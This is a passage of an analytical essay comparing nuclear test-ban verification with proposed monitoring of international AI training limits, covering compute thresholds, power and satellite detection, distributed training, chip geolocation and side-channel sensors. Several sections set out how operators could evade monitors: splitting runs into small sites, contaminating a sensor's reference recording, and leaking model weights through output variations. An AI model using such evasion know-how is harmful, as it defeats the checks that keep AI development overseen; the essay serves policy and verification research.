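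Such visits would not need 30 votes or the treaty's entry into force. But the host would choose what to show and when, and one tour of a tunnel would prove little about what happened there in 2020. Regular visits with agreed instruments would be more useful, especially if visitors could place radiation detectors beside an experiment before it took place. The detectors might then pick up a chain reaction far too small for any distant station to detect, though perhaps not the very smallest. Each government would have to decide how much of its own weapons work to reveal in return.

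## The physical conditions that make remote monitoring work, and whether AI training meets them

The monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests without having a station in the country. Some researchers want governments to be able to check compliance with limits on artificial intelligence from a similar distance. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argued that countries are much more likely to agree on such limits if they can catch one another cheating. They looked for ways to detect forbidden training runs and forbidden data centres.

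A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips in a data centre process huge amounts of text and other data, gradually adjusting the numbers that make up the model. Researchers measure a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, and several proposed treaties would cap that number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that would ban runs outright, starting at thresholds between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. After training, similar chips run the finished model for users, a process called inference.

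Distant sensors can detect nuclear tests because the explosions largely meet six conditions.

| Condition | In the nuclear record |
|---|---|
| Energy released in an instant | A bomb releases its energy in about a millionth of a second |
| A shared medium that crosses borders | Rock, ocean and air carry the signal to other countries |
| A product with no common innocent source | Argon-37 in soil gas far above its natural level |
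| A background that can be mapped | Decades of earthquake records, and surveys of civilian xenon |
| Past events to calibrate against | Soviet and American tests of known yield |
| A lower limit on the size of a useful test | Explosions below a ton teach a weapons designer little |

AI training meets these conditions much less well than nuclear tests do, though nuclear tests don't meet all of them perfectly either. Reactors and isotope factories also release xenon, and a large cavity can muffle a small explosion.

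### The energy of a bomb, spread over three months

Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, which is within the range of the proposed limits. Suppose each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Then

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 97 gigawatt-hours ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules

That is the energy of about 84 kilotons of TNT. An explosion of that yield in hard rock would have a seismic magnitude of about 5.9 by the Semipalatinsk formula, not far below North Korea's largest test. But if the training run took 90 days, it would use about 32,000 chips and draw a steady 45 megawatts, as much as about 37,500 American homes. The bomb would release the same energy in an instant, at almost eight trillion times the power.

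The IDC's standard seismic detector responds to sudden rises in the signal, so a source that ran steadily for three months would not trigger it and would become part of the background.

The assumptions about the chips are reasonable for Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a unit for counting other chips. Its top speed with 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion operations a second, so the assumed 400 trillion is about 40 per cent of that. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes the same share. The H100 itself draws 0.7 kilowatts, but Parshall estimates that the rest of the server raises this to about 1 kilowatt and that cooling raises it to about 1.6. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity. The table applies Parshall's power estimates to the same run.

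| Hardware | Power per H100-equivalent | Energy for 10²⁶ operations | As TNT | Steady power over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption above | 1.4 kW | 97 GWh | 84 kt | 45 MW |
| H100 | 1.6 kW | 111 GWh | 96 kt | 51 MW |
| B200, air-cooled | 1.0 kW | 69 GWh | 60 kt | 32 MW |
| GB200, liquid-cooled | 0.85 kW | 59 GWh | 51 kt | 27 MW |

Chips also work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the GB200 used the same share of its top speed, an 8-bit run of this size would need about 14 megawatts. The 84-kiloton figure is therefore fair for an H100 but more than three times too high for the most efficient case.

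This trend will probably continue. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research group's public directory of data centres, estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The projection for the third quarter of 2028 works out at 0.44 kilowatts.

### How far heat and sound travel

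Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Wasil and colleagues thought infrared images were especially promising because so much heat is hard to mask. But air and water dilute heat within a short distance, whereas rock carries a seismic wave across a continent.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, worked through an extreme case, a secret data centre on the seabed with the power of 100,000 H100s. The water passing over it would warm by

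ΔT = P / (c · v · w · d)

where P is the heat released each second, c the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree (about 4 million joules), v the speed of the current, w the width of the site and d the depth over which the water mixes. For 200 megawatts, a width of 100 metres, a mixing depth of 10 metres and a current of 0.17 metres a second, the answer is about 0.3 °C. The sea surface varies by that much naturally, and most coastal currents are faster. In calm water the warming could exceed 2 °C, so a lake or sheltered bay would be a poor hiding place.

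Sound would not carry far either. The transformers at such a site would hum steadily at 100 or 120 cycles a second, depending on the country's mains supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a listening buoy could detect the hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away, so the buoy would usually have to be inside the host's territorial waters. The SOFAR channel carried a sound from the San Juan more than 6,000 kilometres, but no existing underwater data centre is deeper than about 36 metres, which is far above the channel at most latitudes. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies, so even a clear recording would not identify the source.

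### What satellites can see

Outsiders can instead bring sensors within range of a site by using satellites, which can photograph another country without its permission. Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to photograph, but Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this clue disappears as sites get smaller.

| Size in H100s | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
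| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

At the smallest of these sizes, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container.

In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. They caution that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Even if such a program wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, it would raise about 5,900 false alarms.

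A run drawing 45 megawatts is well above Clymer's limit. The same run spread over a year would need only 11 megawatts, and on efficient chips it would fall below the limit.

Analysts can also use satellite images to watch a site being built. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the usual signs of a data centre: a very large, flat-roofed hall, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators and clusters of big cooling fans. A building of similar size with lorries all around its edges is more likely a warehouse. Images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, Tennessee, did not match what the companies had announced, so satellite images are a useful check on public claims.

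FAS concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and accepts that satellite images cannot show the chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that this makes it hard to work out how many chips a site has, what type they are, or how much power they use. FAS replies that the images still allow broad estimates of capacity. Both positions seem right, and the disagreement is mostly about how much precision a treaty would need.

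Teague and colleagues also think the best time to look for the seabed site would be during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. But Teague and colleagues think it would be much easier to cheat with an underground site or one disguised as an ordinary factory. Monitoring construction would also miss any site finished before a treaty took effect.

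Other emissions are less promising. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss electronic eavesdropping only in general terms, because a careful operator can suppress the signals it relies on. In a conventional training run, the chips exchange most of their data inside one building, so little of it reaches outside cables. A run spread over several sites sends data between them, but Parshall's calculations assume a connection of only one gigabit a second per site, which many ordinary businesses also have.

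### Training, chatbots and bitcoin

In December 2025 the British satellite company SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The company said the image showed activity in the cooling systems and substations. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company. Heat can show that a data centre is running, but not what it is calculating.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) likewise says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Even researchers who find a site and estimate its chips may not know who uses it. Epoch AI's directory marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even after a perfect analysis, it may still be "in the dark about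 who uses" the site.

Training is only one of many legitimate uses for these chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or runs systems that recommend videos and products. The leading developers also use many of their own chips for inference.

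The closest thing to a distinctive product of training is a regular pattern in its electricity use. Thousands of chips calculate together, exchange their results and start the next step together, so their power use rises and falls at regular intervals. Inference responds to users' requests, which arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) modelled a power meter that takes 20 readings a second. Training, but not inference, produced a sharp peak in the signal at the frequency of the repeated steps.

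This could distinguish training from running chatbots, which no satellite can do. But most American commercial smart meters take a reading only every 15 minutes or every hour, which is too slow to record the rhythm. The operator also chooses the equipment between the chips and the meter, which can smooth out the rhythm, especially if it includes batteries. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, produces the same kind of peak, so the rhythm alone would not prove that anyone had trained a large new model. Installing the meter also requires access to the site or its power supply, so the meter is closer to the sensors that some researchers propose putting inside data centres than to a distant seismometer.

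### A crowded background and secret yields

Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads, and the United States alone had 137 of them with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. Analysts could probably map the largest sites, but companies are building so fast that the map would need constant revision, whereas earthquake zones change much more slowly.

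For smaller loads, even basic counts are unreliable. Parshall found that one Texas electricity retailer reports 315,197 industrial customers, while the companies that own the state's power lines report 24,776 industrial accounts in total. The retailer and the power line companies apparently define "industrial" differently.

Counting chips is another way to map the background. Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It had located the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the chips, though it had looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as the H100 could carry out about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Most of the missing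 chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, but the uncertainty is far larger than the single run a treaty would try to detect.

Calibration works for only part of the problem. Engineers have measured how much power servers with known chips use, so they can roughly estimate how many chips a 45-megawatt site could run. To estimate the size of a training run, they must also know how long it lasted, how efficiently it used the chips and what else the site was doing. Companies usually keep this information secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation behind its Claude models (凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)).

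Seismologists studying North Korea's tests could at least borrow formulas from other test sites, and the physics of rock doesn't change from decade to decade. A formula linking a data centre's power to the ability of the models it trains would go out of date within a year or two.

### Splitting a run among small sites

A conventional training run keeps its chips together because they must exchange results constantly. DiLoCo, a method introduced in 2023, relaxes this requirement by having each site train its own complete copy of the model for many steps before exchanging changes with the others. An operator can therefore divide one large load into many small ones, much as a nuclear tester might set off an explosion in a cavity to shrink its signal.

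Parshall asked whether the electricity grid could reveal such islands in the United States. The smallest island considered had 16 H100s, the largest cluster that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. It would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, over 20 times as much as an average home, so hiding it on a household meter would be nearly impossible. An island with its own commercial meter would also stand out, because most businesses use much less electricity at night. Among 796 metered buildings with average loads of at least 50 kilowatts, only six had demand as flat as an island's.

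Switching an island on also causes a sudden increase in power demand. At a substation meter carrying about one megawatt, ordinary changes in load would hide that increase during the day, but at night it would be seven or eight times the usual noise.

Utilities have found loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they did this at about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility BC Hydro compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and used the gaps to find the thefts. It eventually cut theft by more than 80 per cent. This is good evidence for the method, but an AI operator who paid for its electricity would leave no gap.

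Such an operator could hide an island behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that use at least five times as much electricity as a 16-chip island, and assumes that inspectors visit them at random. If k of N possible hosts conceal an island, the chance that n visits miss them all is about

(1 − k/N)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 per cent gives n ≈ 3N/k. For a run of 10²⁶ operations over two years, an operator would need about 131 islands, so inspectors would need about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. Parshall's fuller calculation gives similar results and includes a worse case, in which small islands are hidden inside much larger hosts.

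| Size of run | 16-chip islands needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

All the figures are for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one island, assuming that every visit to a host with an island finds it. For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Larger training runs are easier to detect because they need more islands, each with its own host, electricians and repairs.

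Limits on memory would make it harder to split a training run. Each island has to hold the whole model, so an operator with little memory must train a smaller model on more data to reach the same ability. If each island stayed within the proposed treaty's memory limit, a run of 10²⁷ operations would need 33,838 islands instead of 1,313. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, the limit would only raise the number from 13 to 15.

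These results are encouraging for a government policing private companies on its own territory, which is the case Parshall studied. They don't carry over to one state checking another, because no foreign meter can record a data centre's load the way seismic stations abroad can record a hidden explosion. The state doing the checking would depend on the grid operator for honest data, and a cheating government could alter the records or generate the power off the grid, a possibility Parshall sets aside.

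### Less computation for the same ability

Small nuclear explosions are the least useful, for physical reasons that do not change. The size of a useful training run, by contrast, has been falling because developers keep finding algorithms that produce a model of the same ability with fewer operations.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records (reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, backslashN writes that McCandlish confirmed that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first.

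Under the original assumption of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a run of 10²⁵ operations draws about 4.5 megawatts for 90 days. That is less than half the power a site needed for Clymer's program to recognise it. McCandlish said that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ as a regulatory threshold since June, because 10²⁶ could miss some capable models. A domestic law can use the lower threshold if companies report their own runs, but enforcing it by satellite would be much harder.

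The power needed for a given amount of training can fall quickly. Parshall cites a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, the work of a 45-megawatt run would need only 10 megawatts after about 16 months, even if chips did not improve. The researcher Robi Rahman, modelling the proposed treaty, assumes a slower gain of 50 per cent a year, at which the same drop would take almost four years. A treaty might therefore give its monitors more time, but only if it slowed research.

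A developer can also improve an existing model instead of training a new one. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet performed almost identically on the measure that Kaplan used for the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. One of the treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid further training of more than 10²³ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, 32 chips could perform that many operations in 90 days on about 45 kilowatts, as much power as a few dozen homes use.

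Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the computation needed for a dangerous model shrinks. They expect tracking new chips from the factory to be less likely to fail, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also give satellite images only a supporting role. Their main methods rely on the chips themselves, devices attached to them and people who work with them.

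### Why the largest sites may still matter most

backslashN called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computation. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require. "Most" Claude models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. Nesov guessed that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods three times as efficient would still need 10²⁶ to match it. These are guesses by an outsider, and Nesov had to revise some earlier ones after Kaplan's post. But the logic is sound: a company with better algorithms and a huge data centre can usually build a stronger model than one with the same algorithms and a small data centre. McCandlish also said that computing power remains an important foundation for AI research.

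Very large training runs are still hard to hide. Parshall calculates that performing 10²⁷ operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s in one place, even with fast 8-bit arithmetic and no interruptions. They would draw 32 megawatts and fill at least 5,000 square metres, including cooling. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to disguise such a load, and most are well-documented places such as refineries and steel mills.

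Large training runs also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues use this record to argue that a secret site on the seabed would be very difficult to run. A hidden site on land would be easier to maintain, but it would need regular deliveries and staff who could reveal its existence.

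If the greatest dangers come from the strongest models, a network that found only the largest sites would still be useful. It would show which countries could compete at the frontier of AI and warn of a sudden expansion. The benefit would be temporary for any given level of ability, because others could later reach that level with smaller training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a determined state might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

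Monitors who found a large site would also have to determine whether it was being used for a forbidden run. If Google's Omaha site used all its chips at the speed assumed earlier, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. A government with a data centre like that would not need to hide the building, only what the chips were doing.

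## What a standing monitoring network for AI would need

To learn what the chips in a known data centre are doing, monitors would have to attach instruments to the chips or their cables, and the owner would have to let them in. The test-ban network also depends on permission. Its seismometers can record an explosion on another continent, but the network works only as long as the states that host its stations cooperate.

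### What the members of the test-ban network have agreed to

The treaty forbids one kind of act, a nuclear explosion. Governments argue about the smallest cases, but they all know what sort of event the stations should detect.

Host countries accept a foreign organisation's equipment on their territory. Their facility agreements exempt the CTBTO from taxes and customs duties and grant it legal immunities. Hosts have to honour these terms constantly, because the equipment keeps breaking down and wearing out. In 2025 the CTBTO supported work at more than 130 stations, on site or remotely, and delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries.

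Members also share the evidence: every signatory can obtain the same signed data and judge it for itself.

A standing network needs money every year, and the CTBTO's funding has become less reliable. By the end of 2025 it had collected about 84 per cent of that year's contributions, down from about 94 per cent a year earlier, and only 104 of its 187 members had paid in full. In May 2026 the *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* invited the secretariat to share any contingency plans in case the money did not arrive.

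### When stations stop sending data

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Starting two days later, some of Russia's radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that only two of the seven were still sending by 13 August, and that two more had resumed by 20 August. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Global network's nuclear sensors in Russia went offline after suspected Skyfall missile*, counted four stations that had stopped sending, beginning with the two nearest the explosion. That is one fewer than Webb's figures imply, perhaps because another station was already off.

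The missing data could have helped foreign analysts understand a secret weapon, even though the explosion was not a nuclear test. Some analysts thought Russia had been testing a cruise missile powered by a small reactor, and others suspected an ordinary rocket carrying a radioisotope power source. Of the two, only a reactor that had been running would have released a mixture of fresh fission products.

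Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that sending data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business, according to The Moscow Times (2019). The order in which the stations stopped is suspicious but doesn't prove tampering. If only the communication links failed, the stations could have stored their measurements and sent them later. If someone switched off the air pumps, the samples for those days are lost, and digital signatures, which can reveal altered data, can't replace them.

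Ryabkov was largely right that the treaty did not oblige Russia to send data, because it is not in force. The other argument is weaker because, although the treaty bans only explosions, an air sampler collects whatever the wind brings, and the CTBTO gives the results to every member. A country that hosts a sampler therefore shares more than evidence about nuclear tests, and may regret doing so if it has some other kind of accident.

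The dispute over China's stations began when the U.S. Department of State's *Executive Summary of Findings on Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control* (2020) accused China of "frequently blocking the flow of data" from them to Vienna. The department listed this among its reasons for concern about Lop Nor.

A CTBTO spokeswoman, however, said that all the certified Chinese stations stopped sending data in 2018, when their testing and certification ended, and that all five resumed in August 2019 after China and the CTBTO agreed on contracts for running them, the Arms Control Association reported. This explains why the stations stopped together, but not why the department's complaint used the word "frequently". The department's next report left the complaint out. Still, the stations sent no data for at least seven months, and a contract dispute leaves the same gap in the record as deliberate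 obstruction.

The CTBTO continued to cooperate with China and Russia. In 2025 it certified an infrasound station in China, sent staff to maintain two Chinese radionuclide stations, and ran a course in Dubna for the operators of Russian stations.

The test-ban network can work despite such gaps because stations in neighbouring countries may record the same explosion. A meter inside a data centre has no such backup, so an AI agreement would need a rule about missing data. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. One of the draft treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss is stricter, and would require any hardware that inspectors could not verify to be switched off, with continued checks that it stayed off.

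### What the AI proposals would measure

Wasil and colleagues made an early list of ten methods for monitoring AI. A government could use five of them without the monitored state's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need that state's consent. The last two methods, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses, need chip makers' help.

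Wasil and colleagues also suggested ways around the first five. An operator might build a data centre inside a power station, buy chips through shell companies, or keep the staff small so that few people could talk. Even inspectors probably couldn't detect a forbidden training run unless the chips kept activity logs, since a rack of chips looks the same whatever it is calculating.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips themselves, because few companies make them and a developer can spread one run over many buildings. Inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none left. Later, chips might report their own location. A trusted server would send a chip a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip's distance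 d is at most

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply within two milliseconds puts the chip no more than 300 kilometres away. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not nearer. The weak point is the secret key with which the chip signs the reply. If an operator extracts it, another computer can answer in the chip's place.

Knowing where the chips are does not show what they do, so the second step would be a kind of bookkeeping. The operator would declare every job, inspectors would check a sample, and the operator would then have to show that too little computing time was left for a forbidden run:

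unexplained operations = capacity × time − declared operations

Inspectors would need to account for computation very precisely at large sites. A site with 100,000 H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of that total. An error of a few per cent in estimating how heavily the chips were used could hide the whole run.

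Inspectors could check a declared training job by repeating part of it. They would choose a random stretch of training between two saved copies of the model, run it again from the first copy and see whether the result came close to the second. The operator would not want to hand over its model and data, and the inspectors would not trust the operator's computers. The check would therefore need a separate cluster that both sides could guard, and nobody has built one.

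*Mechanisms* also proposes limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast links inside it and very slow ones to the outside. Text for users would still get through easily, but a copy of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take almost four and a half hours to send at one gigabit a second. This is one of the simpler ideas and would need only minor changes to existing equipment. It is less effective against training methods such as DiLoCo, which need few exchanges between groups.

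Baker and colleagues cover the widest range. They consider rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months and propose six kinds of evidence, each of which might eventually be enough on its own. The table combines their assessments with those in *Mechanisms*.

| Method | Where it sits | What it could reveal | Readiness | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | In the data centre | How many chips there are, and whether any leave | Possible now | What the chips compute |
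| Security features in chips | Inside the chip | The code, data and model in use | Limited versions exist, with severe security problems | Anything that a flaw lets the operator fake |
| Network taps | On cables between chips or servers | Whether the traffic fits the declared job | Needs research; one related device might take under two years | Work that sends little data past the tap |
| Analogue sensors | On power supplies, or near the chips | Roughly how much work the chips do, and of what kind | Needs research | The content of the work |
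| Whistleblowers and interviews | Among the staff | Any violation that staff know about | Close to ready | Violations by a small, loyal team |
| National intelligence | Outside the other side's control | Possibly anything, including hidden sites | In use for other treaties | Unknown, and hard to prove to others |

Security features inside the chips could give the most detailed evidence, but they are hard to trust. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in security technology from Intel and its rival chip maker AMD. A state-backed operator could also take its time attacking the chips in its own building. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, so a serious one might mean replacing the chips.

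Separate devices avoid some of this, because engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to existing chips. Each side would still worry about what the other had built into them. Baker and colleagues suggest using open designs that both sides examine, scanning the finished devices, and completely dismantling a random few. They expect operators to be able to get around both chip features and attached devices until research is much further along.

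### Prototypes from 2026

Researchers have begun to test the sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. The coil samples the current's varying magnetic field ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to the software.

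Training is detectable mainly when the chip updates the model's parameters, because the chip then spends much of its time moving data to and from memory and the current drops briefly. The researchers tried to disguise this in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, for the fourth, which mixed ordinary inference with short updates to a small part of the model. Adding a rule that checked for the drop in current raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with full training of the same model, so even a developer who evaded detection would need more computing time.

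A classifier of this kind has to recognise forms of training that its designers may not have foreseen. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used software that learned only what the declared work (inference and idling) looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. In a day of tests on another H200, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

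One false alarm in a working day is very good for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Monitors could ignore most of these by counting only alarms that occur on many chips at once, as the IDC ignores a tremor that only one station records, but nobody has tried this on a large cluster.

The reference recording of declared work is the more serious weakness, because inspectors make it on the operator's own chips. Kimpson's software scores each five-second stretch of activity by how unusual it is, and sets its alarm level so that 5 per cent of the reference stretches lie above it. If the operator secretly trains a model for slightly more than 5 per cent of the recording, that training raises the alarm level. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of reference work made the monitor miss every stretch of one kind of hidden training.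 The monitor would still have detected openly declared training almost perfectly, so inspectors who tested it that way would not have noticed the problem.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose watching the data that enter and leave the building. A device on the outside cables would calculate a hash of all the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change but does not disclose them. The inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they could pick some at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation. If a fraction p of the records are false, k random checks will find at least one with probability

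1 − (1 − p)^k

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance, however much traffic there is.

The operator might try to hide messages in details of the traffic that nobody normally reads, so the device overwrites those details with random numbers. Whoever chose the numbers could also hide messages in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Optical splitters give both sides a copy of the traffic, so neither has to trust the other's processor.

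Data could still leak through the AI's own answers. Even without tampering, two runs of a model on the same input can differ slightly, and an operator could encode data in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer. Making the computation exactly repeatable would reduce the leak. The device also would not stop secret training. It would make the resulting model hard to remove, but a company could still use it inside the same building.

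Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

### Nuclear safeguards as the closer model

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international control of AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only one includes geophysical sensing, which covers seismology and infrasound.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is therefore a better model than the test-ban network. States declare their material to the IAEA, and its inspectors visit the declared plants, count the material and install seals and cameras. Wasil and colleagues note that the agency also uses satellite images to check the declarations and plan visits.

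Nuclear safeguards can miss sites that a country doesn't declare. The State Department's 2020 report says Syria secretly built a reactor at Al Kibar, which Israel bombed in 2007. Inspectors could not have had cameras there because Syria had never declared the building. In 2019, IAEA inspectors did find particles of processed uranium at an undeclared site in Iran. An AI training run leaves no such particles, and its operator can erase the files, though staff and purchase records are harder to erase.

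A monitoring network for AI would need to combine several methods for the same reason. Meters and taps at declared sites would force a cheat to use hidden chips. Supply records would limit how many chips could disappear, and the search for the rest would rely on satellites, customs officers and whistleblowers. Control over supply is unusually promising because so few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

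Combining methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each had a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88 per cent

One precaution may defeat several detection methods. A small underground site with a few loyal staff is harder for satellites to find and less likely to produce a whistleblower. Financial rewards can sometimes persuade people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud, under which three informants against the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. But a state could make informing far riskier than a bank can.

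Monitoring AI differs most clearly from monitoring nuclear tests in the secrets it could expose. Seismograms contain few secrets, so the CTBTO can share them with every member. Data from an AI company may include its models, its methods and its customers' messages. Even measurements of electric current are sensitive, because other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and parameters. A slower sensor might help, because its record should contain fewer secrets, and Gargiulo and Kulp's software worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256.

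Scientists in other countries repeated the analysis of the Kara Sea event of 1997, but they could not do the same for AI if inspectors received only hashes and test results. The software in the secure facility would in effect determine whether the operator had complied. The CTBTO has always left that judgment to governments, and leaving it to them would be much harder if they could not see the evidence.

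The cost depends on the method. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, almost 40 times the CTBTO's total resources since 1997. Epoch AI later counted about five times as many AI chips. Attached sensors should be far cheaper, but someone would have to install, guard and repair them. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably have to be on site all the time.

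Existing chips are the hardest to track. New chips can be tracked from the factory through supply records, but for older ones, including the million or so that may be untraceable, an agreement would depend on what each state declared at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may be the hardest problem of all.

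A mixed system still seems the best of the available designs. It could make a large forbidden run slow, expensive and dependent on many people keeping quiet, but it could not guarantee that no forbidden run had taken place.

### Choosing what to forbid

Engineers cannot finish designing the sensors until governments decide what to ban. Most of the draft agreements would limit the number of operations in a training run. Two of the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above 10²⁷ operations and require a licence for those above 10²⁵. One of the two would also limit computing speed to 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the other to 10²⁰.

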